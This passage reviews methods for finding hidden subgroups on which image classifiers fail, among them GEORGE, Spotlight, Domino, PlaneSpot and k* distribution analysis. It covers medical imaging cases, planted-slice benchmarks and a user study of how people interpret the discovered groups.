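Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays showing a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) also showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. If the training set was similar, the network could have recognised most cases by detecting the drain. That would not help with patients who have just arrived at hospital and have no drain yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

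The network's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked X-rays with a pneumothorax above those without one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold where the network correctly cleared half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the pneumothorax cases with drains and 15% of those without.

A radiologist made this discovery without clustering, by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labelled the drains in the test set so the team could measure the difference.

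The researchers tested afterwards whether clustering could have found the same problem. They applied k-means to the network's final feature vectors for the pneumothorax X-rays, using two, three, four and five clusters. For each number, they picked, from the clusters with more than 100 X-rays, the two whose error rates differed most, and then kept the pair whose centroids were farthest apart. In the cluster with the higher error rate, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, compared with 84% in the other.

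The procedure selected for a difference in error rates, so that difference is not evidence of a subclass. The difference in drains is better evidence, because neither k-means nor the selection used the drain labels. But the researchers could only calculate it because an expert had already labelled the drains. Without those labels, an analyst would have had a group of X-rays that the classifier often got wrong, and would have needed enough medical knowledge to notice that most of them showed no drain. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon also credit the human audit with the finding and say that k-means helped in some tasks but not others.

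The gap in performance doesn't prove that the network relied on drains either. Untreated cases may be harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could have exaggerated the gap. A subclass's rarity can also cause a gap. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

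Not every network has this weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial network on several subgroups, including patients with drains. In each subgroup, its performance was statistically no worse than on the whole test set, within a margin set in advance.

### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed a method called GEORGE that clusters each class and uses the clusters to train a better network. It needs no subclass labels and works as follows:

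1. It trains a network on the class labels in the ordinary way.
2. It takes the penultimate-layer representations of each class, reduces their dimensions with UMAP, and clusters them.
3. It trains a new network to reduce the loss of whichever cluster has the highest average loss. (The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label.)
4. It keeps the version of the new network that does best on its worst cluster in a separate set of pictures.

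Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures, but these often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore uses silhouette scores to choose the number of clusters, splits the data further to find small groups, and discards the splits that look spurious.

If cluster g contains n_g pictures, the third step minimises

max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ_{i in g} loss(i)

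Suppose a class has two clusters, one of 90 pictures and one of 10. One network has an average loss of 0.1 on the large cluster and 1 on the small one, or 0.19 over all 100 pictures. A second network has losses of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.23 overall. Ordinary training favors the first network because its overall loss is lower, while GEORGE favors the second because its loss on the worse cluster is lower.

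The researchers tested GEORGE on four tasks. The table gives accuracy, except for skin lesions, where it gives AUROC.

| Task | A subclass that causes trouble | Worst subclass, ordinary | Worst subclass, GEORGE | All pictures, ordinary | All pictures, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Birds on the "wrong" background | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | 8s, after removing 95% of them | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
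| Blond or not blond (CelebA) | Blond men | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Malignant or benign skin lesions | Benign lesions with no coloured patch in the picture | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

The largest gains were about 13 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 22, but that comes from a version of the bird experiment in which the pictures used for the fourth step contained more of the rare combinations.

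GEORGE didn't improve the results for skin lesions, although its clusters were informative. Almost half of the benign pictures contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify, and the clusters separated these from the rest. In 70% of the training runs, at least 77% of the lesions in one cluster had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with below 7% in every other cluster. The ordinary network's AUROC was only 0.875 on the biopsy cases, and training with the true subclass labels didn't raise it. Sohoni and colleagues point out that some subclasses are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Giving them more weight in training can't fix that, but a hospital would still benefit from knowing about them.

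### What successful retraining proves

When GEORGE improves a network, the improvement shows that the clusters contained information useful for training, but not why the original network misclassified any particular picture.

A cluster can be useful for retraining without describing the errors it contains, let alone explaining them. In the bird experiment, one cluster contained about 91% of the water birds on land, but they made up only about 19% of its members. Most of the others must have been water birds on water, so a person looking through the cluster might not have noticed the land backgrounds. Retraining with such clusters still raised accuracy on the worst subclass by 13 points.

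The results also depend on which version of the network the researchers keep. When they chose it using the true subclass labels, ordinary training reached 68.8% on the worst subclass instead of 63.3%. GEORGE reached 83.8% when its version was chosen the same way, so its advantage didn't come only from this choice.

### When the subclass doesn't separate

GEORGE can only find a subclass that forms a cluster in the representation. Sohoni and colleagues expect some separation between subclasses because the network computes its answer from the penultimate layer alone. If two subclasses of the same class had the same distribution in that layer, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a difference in accuracy means that their distributions differ.

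But they can differ without forming separate clusters, as happened with the blond men in CelebA. GEORGE's best cluster contained 88% of them, but men made up only 14% of the cluster. The training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women, so the cluster must have included about 7,500 women, a third of the total. Men were much more likely than women to fall in this cluster, but they were so rare that women still outnumbered them. Giving the cluster more weight therefore mostly gave more weight to women. With the true subclass labels, the worst subclass's accuracy reached 89.3%, compared with GEORGE's 53.7%.

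Sohoni and colleagues then clustered features from BiT, a separate network pretrained on a very large collection of pictures. Men made up 93% of the best cluster, which contained 68% of the blond men, and retraining with these clusters raised the worst subclass's accuracy to 87.3%. The pictures therefore contained the information needed to separate the men, but the original network's penultimate layer didn't group them separately. On the other three tasks, GEORGE did better with the network's own features, so BiT isn't a general solution. Without subclass labels, it would be hard to know which features to use.

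Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a similar failure with MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Their network did badly on degenerative joint disease, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative cases made up 43% of the abnormal X-rays, but only 12% of the high-error cluster found by k-means and 8% of the low-error cluster. Most of them apparently lay outside both clusters. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the cases as abnormal, so training did little to make the network learn a consistent representation of them.

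### Clustering only the uncertain pictures

One way to stop a large subclass from swamping a small one is to remove most of the easy pictures before clustering. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) did this with a method called MID in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. On the same CelebA task, they kept only pictures with mid-range activations in the output layer, where the score for "blond" or "not blond" was close to zero.

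They took 2,000 pictures for each of the two scores, which left 3,839 after they removed duplicates. The network had misclassified 1,137 of these, an error rate of about 30%, compared with 1.3% for the whole training set. The selection included 55% of the network's errors, but presumably missed many that the network made confidently.

Next, the researchers used BLIP, a vision-language model, to answer "Is this person blonde?" for each picture, and removed the 1,679 pictures where its answer differed from the label. This removed some clear labelling mistakes, but it could also have removed useful pictures if BLIP had the same difficulty with blond men as the network.

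The researchers then applied k-means to the penultimate-layer representations of the remaining 2,160 pictures, which included both blond and non-blond people. They started with two clusters and settled on three, after looking at 50 pictures from each:

- One cluster contained unusual pictures, for example with strange lighting or hair colours.
- Another contained blond people, both men and women, with features that the researchers described as masculine, such as a large chin or short hair.
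- The third contained women whose hair was auburn or between blond and brown.

The researchers decided that the network had good reason to be uncertain about the unusual pictures and the in-between hair colours, but not about the people with masculine features, whose hair was clearly blond. They therefore retrained only the final layer, using that last cluster and randomly selected training pictures. Accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

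Two comparisons support the method. When O'Mahony and colleagues clustered all the pictures instead of only the uncertain ones, they found no cluster that revealed the problem. The benefit of retraining also depended on which uncertain pictures they used. Retraining on the cluster of in-between hair colours didn't help the worst group, and retraining on randomly chosen clusters sometimes made the network worse.

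These comparisons support the choice of cluster, but not the name the researchers gave it. The people in the cluster also tended to have short or tightly tied-back hair, so the network may have made mistakes on them because less hair was visible rather than because of their face shape. An analyst who called the cluster "short hair" could have retrained the network on the same pictures and got the same improvement.

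O'Mahony and colleagues also relied on judgement to choose the number of clusters, which they increased until they saw a pattern, and then to decide which kinds of uncertainty were acceptable. They suggest a language model could eventually help with these decisions but recommend keeping a person involved for now, especially when nobody knows in advance what the spurious cue might be.

### Other ways to find subclasses

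When activations don't separate a subclass, the contributions of different parts of the picture to the network's answer might. *Class Introspection* (Kage and Andreadis, 2021) proposes calculating these contributions and clustering them within each predicted class. For example, a network may label both red and green apples "apple", but because of different features. The method resembles HUDD's use of relevance scores, but also includes correctly classified pictures.

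*Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for finding subgroups in medical images when the records needed to define them are incomplete or unavailable. The failures that matter to doctors don't always follow the information that developers have, such as a patient's age or sex, so CAPRA is meant to supply the groups needed by methods that retrain a network to do better on its worst group.

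## Finding groups of errors with Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot

GEORGE forms its clusters without using the network's errors, so a small group of failures can be hidden in a large cluster, as the blond men were. Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot use the errors, or the network's predicted probabilities, to find the groups. Researchers call this slice discovery. A slice is a set of pictures that share a property, and the aim is to find slices on which the network does badly, even if nobody has labelled the property.

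### Searching for a region of high loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched the penultimate layer for regions where the network's loss is high. Their method places a centre μ among the representations and gives each picture i, with representation h_i, a weight:

k_i = max(1 − τ‖h_i − μ‖², 0)

A picture at the centre has a weight of 1. The weight falls with distance until it reaches zero, and a larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The program adjusts the centre and the width to maximise the weighted average loss

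(Σ_i k_i × loss_i) / (Σ_i k_i)

while keeping the total weight Σ_i k_i above a minimum S.

Suppose one picture is at the centre with a loss of 4, another is at a distance of 1 with a loss of 1, and the rest are far away. With τ = 0.25, the weights are 1 and 0.75, and the average loss is 2.71. With τ = 1, only the first picture has any weight, and the average rises to 4. Without a minimum size S, the spotlight would therefore shrink to the single worst picture. Setting S to 1.5 prevents this. To find further groups, the program reduces the losses of the pictures already highlighted and searches again.

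d'Eon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict the perceived gender of faces in FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 photographs. The first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, Black people in poor lighting, and Asian people. FairFace's labels for age and race, which the method hadn't used, confirmed the demographic patterns.

On ImageNet, the spotlights contained broader groups, such as tools, dogs, and green plants with animals hiding among them. The researchers interpreted these as sets of similar classes that the network has trouble telling apart. But each spotlight had to cover about 20 classes or more, because the minimum size was 2% of the 50,000 validation pictures (a total weight of 1,000) and each class has only 50 pictures. The researchers had tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% and chose 2% because smaller spotlights showed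 no common theme and larger ones included too much.

On both collections, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any of 50 clusters from an ordinary Gaussian mixture. This shows that the search works, but the search is designed to maximise average loss. The benefit was less clear for 6,000 chest X-rays. The spotlights picked out X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and X-rays with very high contrast, but both kinds were also easy to notice in a list of the highest-loss pictures.

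### Clustering the network's answers along with the pictures

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used embeddings from outside the network under study. For photographs, these came from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Domino then fits a mixture model in which each slice has a typical embedding, a spread around it, and its own probabilities for the labels and for the network's answers. The fit of picture i to slice j is

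fit(i, j) = P(j) × P(z_i | j) × [P(y_i | j) × P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ

where P(j) is the slice's share of the pictures, z_i is the picture's embedding, y_i is its label and ŷ_i is the network's answer. The program adjusts the slices to maximise Σ_i log Σ_j fit(i, j).

The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and answers get relative to the embedding. Suppose a picture's embedding fits slice A 100 times better than slice B, but the network's answer has a probability of 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B, and everything else is equal. With γ = 1, the picture fits A about 56 times better. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it fits B about 3.6 times better. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the network does well on those slices.

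Domino starts each slice with pictures that mostly share one combination of label and answer, such as cats that the network called dogs. It fits 25 slices, scores each by how much its mix of labels differs from its mix of answers, and returns those with the highest scores. This score can miss errors that cancel out. For example, a slice with 50 cats called dogs and 50 dogs called cats scores zero, although every answer is wrong. Starting each slice mostly from one combination makes such a slice less likely.

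Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that adding the loss to a long embedding as one more number often failed, probably because the other numbers drowned it out. PlaneSpot, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoids this by shortening the vector first:

1. It takes the penultimate-layer representations of the pictures in one class and reduces them to two dimensions, which it rescales to run from 0 to 1. It does this with scvis, a program first used to identify types of cell.
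2. It adds a third number, the probability that the network gives to the true class, multiplied by a weight w.
3. It clusters the results with a Gaussian mixture and chooses the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises extra ones.
4. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 50 errors among 100 pictures scores 25, while one with 9 errors among 10 pictures scores 8.1.

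Plumb and colleagues set w to 0.025, so the whole range of probabilities spans only a fortieth of the map's width. Even so, including the probability raised the average share of planted slices that PlaneSpot found from 57% to 95% in 20 experiments with planted errors. The researchers used these experiments to choose w, so the 95% is probably slightly too high.

Barlow, the 2020 method that found the purses without buckles, takes its features from a robust network, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. It keeps the 20 features most informative about whether the network under study fails, and fits a decision tree with up to three successive splits. Singla and colleagues counted a branch as a failure mode if its error rate was 10 points above the base rate and its error coverage was above 20%. With a single split, 60% of ImageNet's classes had such a branch when the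 researchers grouped pictures by label, compared with 21% when they grouped them by the network's answer. With three splits, the figures rose to 90% and 65%, but a deeper tree can also fit more of the accidental patterns in the pictures.

### When high error is built in

Domino and PlaneSpot use the network's errors to form groups, so a group's high error rate is partly a result of the method, unlike the error rate of a cluster formed without using the errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that is right on 90% of the pictures of zebras with people. A method could gather the other 10% into one group. An analyst who saw only zebras with people in that group, all misclassified, might conclude that the network always fails on such pictures.

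The three methods use the network's errors to different degrees when grouping pictures. Spotlight weights pictures only by their position in the embedding space, so a correctly classified picture right next to an error counts almost as much as the error. Spotlight still chooses the region for its high loss, and when there are many regions to choose from, some will have a high loss by chance. Domino can also put two pictures with the same embedding in different slices because the network got one right and the other wrong.

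PlaneSpot can also separate two pictures at the same point on its map if their third numbers, the network's probabilities, differ. The network computes these probabilities from its penultimate layer, so they restore some information that the reduction to two dimensions removed. PlaneSpot's clusters therefore still describe the network's own representation, whereas Domino's embeddings, like SAFE's, come from another model.

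Checking a description such as "zebras with people" requires pictures chosen because they fit it, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Plumb and colleagues did this for the tench, a freshwater fish that is one of ImageNet's classes. Other researchers had concluded that a network recognised tench by the hands holding them, which suggested that it would fail on tench without people. After looking at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new pictures from the internet of tench in each of three settings. The network was right on all 40 pictures of tench in people's hands, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. They concluded that the earlier description was too broad and that the drop in accuracy came from underwater pictures. This conclusion rests on only five underwater errors, but the result for nets counts against the idea that the network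 needs to see a person.

### Planted slices

Researchers can also test slice discovery on networks whose weaknesses they created themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests, most of them with photographs and the rest with chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice:

- For rare slices, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For correlation slices, they selected training data in which the label went with some other property, as collapsed lungs go with chest drains.
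- For noisy-label slices, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

The evaluation included a test only if the trained network's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the tests, 12 points more than earlier methods. The main measure was the share of a group's top ten pictures that belonged to the planted slice. Only the best-matching group counted, so false alarms did not lower a method's score.

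On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's average on this measure was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE with the same embeddings. On correlation slices, a much simpler method did better, sorting the pictures by label and by the network's answer without using embeddings. A correlation slice consists of the pictures where the cue and the label disagree, such as collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. A network that relies on drains will miss the collapse in the first kind and wrongly report one in the second. Sorting by label and answer therefore comes close to recovering the slice, though a person still has to notice the role of the drains.

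Plumb and colleagues objected that a group can consist entirely of pictures from a slice and still be misleading. If a network fails on pictures of people with glasses and a method returns only the pictures of men, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the network is biased by gender. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, therefore also measures how much of each planted slice a method finds.

SpotCheck consists of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and the network classifies each picture by whether it contains a square. Plumb and colleagues defined each slice by five to seven features, such as a striped orange square with text on a speckled background, and gave every training picture in the slice the wrong label. The trained networks were almost always wrong inside these slices and right on 99% of the pictures outside them. A slice counted as found if at least 80% of its pictures fell into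 groups in which at least 80% of the pictures came from that slice.

The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, where a slice might be "zebras" or "elephants with people". They also used photographs of birds and other animals from the OpenImages collection. The table gives the average share of planted slices that each method found.

| Method | Simple shapes | COCO photographs | OpenImages photographs |
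|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 57% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | 39% |

The results on photographs were worse even though the criteria were easier. On COCO, both thresholds were 50%, and on OpenImages, a method only had to cover 30% of a slice. On the simple shapes, between 2% (PlaneSpot) and 9% (Spotlight) of the returned groups were false alarms. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate this rate for photographs, because a network trained on them also has weaknesses that nobody planted.

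Slices were harder to find when a network had two or three instead of one. More specific slices, which contain fewer pictures, were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight on the simple shapes. Every method had more trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

Many failures happened because a method merged several planted slices into one group. Plumb and colleagues checked whether the representation caused this by inspecting the two-dimensional maps from ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases. In eight of them, a person could easily see the slices as separate groups of points, so the error came from the clustering step.

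The best embedding depended on the pictures. On the simple shapes, replacing CLIP with the network's own activations raised Domino's result from 64% to 80%. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, CLIP did almost 15 points better than the network's activations on average, though the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP suits photographs because it was trained on pictures from the web. For correlation slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a network that relies on a cue is likely to represent that cue in its activations.

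Planting a slice with wrong labels may also make it unusually easy to find in the network's activations, because the network has to recognise those pictures to mislabel them. Real weaknesses may arise because a network fails to recognise something. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that planted slices may differ from natural ones, but the alternatives they tried were less reliable. Mislabelling 30% of the pictures in each slice produced the intended weaknesses in only 5 of 50 experiments. Leaving the pictures out of training never did, which suggests that these networks could handle combinations of familiar shapes and colours that were missing from their training data.

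### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A correct group is useful only if someone can tell what it shows. In Singla and colleagues' study of Barlow, practitioners proposed explanations and remedies for the failures they saw. One practitioner thought the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. Singla and colleagues didn't check whether such ideas were right.

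Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The network, a ResNet-18 that detected objects in COCO photographs, had no planted weaknesses. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of pictures in which the network had missed the object. The random sets were the baseline, since an engineer without a tool might look through a list of errors.

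Each participant saw 12 of the 60 groups, including some from each source, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, participants looked at 20 pictures with the errors marked, then described in words where they thought the network did badly. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that might match the description and confirmed up to 40 by eye. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on a sample of the whole class. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses.

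| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 pictures that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's result was significantly better than the baseline. Domino may have had a small advantage because the researchers searched for matching photographs with CLIP, which Domino also uses. They also searched the same collection that the methods had grouped, so participants may have already seen some of the photographs.

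Participants found Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups easier to describe than random errors, but hypotheses that described a group well were no more likely to be correct. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these groups. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the problem in the zebra example. A method that looks for errors can return an unrepresentative sample of a recognisable kind of picture, which is just as easy to describe as a real weakness.

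Participants also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three participants gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two methods, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. One analyst's explanation may therefore depend on the analyst as well as the pictures. Several participants asked to see more pictures than the 20 in the group, and one wanted to search for others to check a description.

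### Groups described in words, and newer tests

Domino can also describe the slices it finds, because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space. It subtracts the average embedding of a class from the average embedding of the slice and looks for the phrase closest to the difference. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues built the phrases from the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. The planted slice's name or a synonym came first in 35% to 41% of the tests on photographs, depending on the kind of slice, and was among the top ten in 49% to 57%. Even when the name is correct, the network may do well on some of the images it covers.

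Later methods change both how errors are clustered and how the groups are described in words. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) clusters vectors meant to capture how training examples influenced the network's answers, and compares the results with PlaneSpot's on SpotCheck. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, describes a method that translates a classifier's own activations into a space shared with text. For each class, the method compares the average of the correctly classified pictures with the average of the misclassified ones. It uses the difference to suggest attributes that the correctly classified pictures have and the misclassified ones lack, and pictures without those attributes become a candidate slice. In the collapsed-lung example, the attribute could be the chest drain. This method gets its descriptions from the classifier's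 own representation, whereas Domino uses a different one.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices through concepts that people can name, and compares its results with those of Domino and another method, HiBug2. The comparison still uses the share of correct pictures among a group's top ten. It gives Domino CB-SLICE's own list of concepts to choose descriptions from, with phrases such as "A photo of a male with blonde hair" for CelebA, and gives HiBug2 the true concept labels for every picture. This help makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't test whether a method can describe a weakness that nobody thought to put on the list.

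Other recent work has moved towards checking descriptions after forming them. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on whole pictures and simplified spurious cues, such as the backgrounds behind land birds and water birds. It studies networks that locate or outline individual objects, where a failure may depend on how objects are arranged. Its method generates hypotheses about when the network fails and tests them statistically. The paper also introduces a benchmark that labels slices at the level of individual objects.

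In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve an annotator while the slices are still forming. Their program selects examples, and the annotator says whether they belong to the same slice. In tests on detecting toxic comments, the best versions reached competitive accuracy on several slices using only 2–10% of the available information about which comments belonged to them. These tests used text, so they don't show how many images an annotator would need to check for an image classifier.

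## Whether tight clusters predict correct classification

Slice discovery looks for regions where a particular network does badly. Explanations based on clusters often assume more broadly that a network is more likely to classify an image correctly if the image falls in a tight, well-separated cluster than if it falls in a loose cluster or where two clusters overlap. If so, cohesion and separation could be used to predict errors before anyone knew what the errors had in common.

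Researchers have tested whether tight clusters predict correct classification for single pictures, whole classes and whole networks, and a result for one doesn't imply the same for the others. For example, suppose tigers form a looser cluster than zebras and a network misclassifies tigers more often. The misclassified tigers may still be no farther from their neighbours than the correctly classified ones.

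### What cohesion would have to add

Like any other predictor of errors, cohesion has to improve on the network's own confidence to be useful. In an invented example, an analyst measures how close each test picture lies to its nearest training pictures and uses this as a cohesion score. The analyst then checks how well different scores rank errors above correct answers:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
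| Cohesion | 0.85 |
| Confidence | 0.90 |
| Both together | 0.90 |

Cohesion and confidence together predict correct classification no better than confidence alone, although cohesion looks like a good predictor on its own. The two measures can easily overlap, because an image whose representation lies halfway between the cats and the dogs tends to have both low confidence and distant neighbours.

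Cohesion can help predict errors even if it is a weaker predictor than confidence. If cohesion had an AUROC of only 0.65 but the two scores together reached 0.93, higher than confidence alone, cohesion would be helping to identify errors that confidence misses. Comparing the scores separately wouldn't show this, so the analyst has to combine them, for example with a logistic regression that predicts errors from both, and test the combination on new pictures.

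Neighbours can also help to describe an error even when they don't help to predict it. They can show an engineer which training pictures the misclassified one resembles, which a low confidence score doesn't.

### Counting neighbours of the same class

In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) sort the other pictures by their distance from each test picture and find the position of the first one with a different label. They divide this position by the number of pictures in the test picture's class to get k\*. If a cat's 20 nearest neighbours are all cats, the 21st is a dog, and there are 50 cats in total, its k\* is 21/50, or 0.42.

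They then look at the skewness of these values within each class. Skewness is positive when most values are low and a few are high, and negative in the reverse case. This gives three patterns:

- A class is fractured if its skewness is above 0.5. Most of its pictures have a neighbour from another class close by, often because the class consists of small groups with other classes between them.
- It is overlapped if its skewness is between −0.5 and 0.5. Some pictures lie deep inside the class and others in a region that it shares with another class.
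- It is clustered if its skewness is below −0.5. Most pictures lie deep inside a single group.

The table gives the average accuracy for ImageNet classes of each pattern, with the number of classes in brackets.

| Network | Fractured | Overlapped | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.9% (935) | 94.0% (56) | 97.1% (9) |
| Vision transformer | 74.3% (604) | 87.8% (153) | 93.6% (243) |

ResNet-50 is clearly more accurate on the tighter classes, but knowing which classes are fractured does little to locate its errors. The fractured classes contain about 98% of the errors but also 93.5% of the pictures, so their error rate is 25.1%, compared with 23.9% overall. The distinction is mainly useful for picking out the 65 unfractured classes, where the error rate is only about 5.6%.

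Part of the relationship also follows from how k* is calculated. It uses the true labels, and the ResNet-50 figures come from the class scores, so they are circular in the same way as other last-layer distances. Misclassified pictures tend to have a very low k*, so a class with many of them tends to look fractured.

Kotyan and colleagues warn that k* is not an indicator of accuracy. If 80 pictures of bicycles form eight groups of ten, with pictures of other classes between the groups, no bicycle picture can have a k* above 10/80, or 0.125. A network could still classify all 80 correctly.

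Their own results include a similar case. They tested four networks on 16 broad classes with 80 pictures each, and the bicycles had a different pattern in different networks:

| Network | Pattern of the bicycles | Accuracy on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fractured | 97.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Fractured | 100% |
| Vision transformer | Overlapped | 98.75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clustered | 96.25% |

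The bicycles formed a cluster in only one network, and that network made the most mistakes on them. It made just three, too few to show that clustering does harm, but the other networks made even fewer, so a fractured class can have very few errors. ResNet-50's dogs were also fractured, and its accuracy on them was 95%. They were probably fractured because ImageNet has separate classes for different breeds, so training had taught the network to keep the breeds apart.

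The pattern also depends on the layer. In ResNet-50, 837 of ImageNet's classes were fractured in the penultimate layer and 935 in the class scores. At least 98 classes therefore had different patterns in the two layers, even though the network's predictions were the same.

A follow-up, *Linking Robustness and Generalization* (Kotyan, Chen and Vargas, 2024), compared whole networks by averaging skewness over their classes. Among networks designed to withstand altered pictures, those with higher accuracy on both ordinary and altered pictures tended to be less fractured, though most still had positive average skewness. Versions of CLIP showed a similar trend on many collections of pictures. On others, including traffic signs and sketches, average skewness hardly varied between versions, so it can't explain their differences in accuracy.

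Which networks are more fractured also depends on the measure. The follow-up includes two groups of networks trained on CIFAR-10, one resistant to image corruptions and the other to small deliberate changes in any pixel. The first group averaged about 4 fractured classes out of 10, with an average skewness of 1.76. The second averaged 8.6 fractured classes, with an average skewness of 0.38. The second group is therefore more fractured by number of classes but less fractured by average skewness.

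### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The comparisons of classes and networks don't show which of a network's answers are wrong. In *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries using Nearest Neighbors*, Schneider (2023) found the three training pictures nearest to each ImageNet test picture in a late layer. He recorded their average distance from the test picture and used the number that shared its true label as a measure of the neighbourhood's purity.

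Pictures with more distant neighbours tended to have less pure neighbourhoods. The correlation was between −0.29 and −0.49 in three networks, so distance accounted for about 8% to 24% of the variation in purity. The relation to errors was weaker still:

| Network | Mean distance, correct | Mean distance, misclassified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3.985 | 4.099 | 2.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.434 | 1.565 | 9.1% |
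| MobileNetV3-Large | 3.588 | 3.614 | 0.7% |

On average, the misclassified pictures were farther from their neighbours in all three networks, as the claim about cohesion predicts. An AUROC can't be calculated from these averages, but the differences are so small that distance would predict errors well only if it varied very little among the correctly classified pictures.

Schneider also used the neighbours to correct the network. His method, LaSeNN, averages the network's output for a picture with its outputs for the nearest training pictures, usually giving the picture itself a weight of 88%. If the neighbours added no information beyond what was already in the output, averaging should not change accuracy. On ImageNet, it changed about 1% of the answers. In experiments with smaller networks, the benefit depended on the layer used to find the neighbours. The table gives the gain in percentage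 points for the penultimate layer and for the best earlier layer.

| Network and pictures | Penultimate layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Neighbours in the penultimate layer added little, probably because the network computes its output from that layer. Neighbours in earlier layers added more, which suggests that those layers contain some information that the output lacks. But Schneider trained these networks without altering or enlarging the set of training pictures, and they were weak. VGG-13 classified only about half of the CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. Neighbours might add less to a stronger network.

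### Distance scores against confidence

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a distance-based alternative to confidence that doesn't need the true label. They first remove the most isolated training examples from each class, though they skipped this step for the larger image collections. For a new example, the trust score is

trust = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

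where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining training example. If a network answers "dog" for a picture that is 2 from the nearest dog and 1 from the nearest cat, the trust score is 0.5. A score below 1 means that the nearest training example disagrees with the network.

The trust score ranked errors better than confidence did on five standard datasets with relatively few input features. This held for neural networks and two other kinds of classifier. The advantage shrank as a neural network for recognising digits became more accurate with training.

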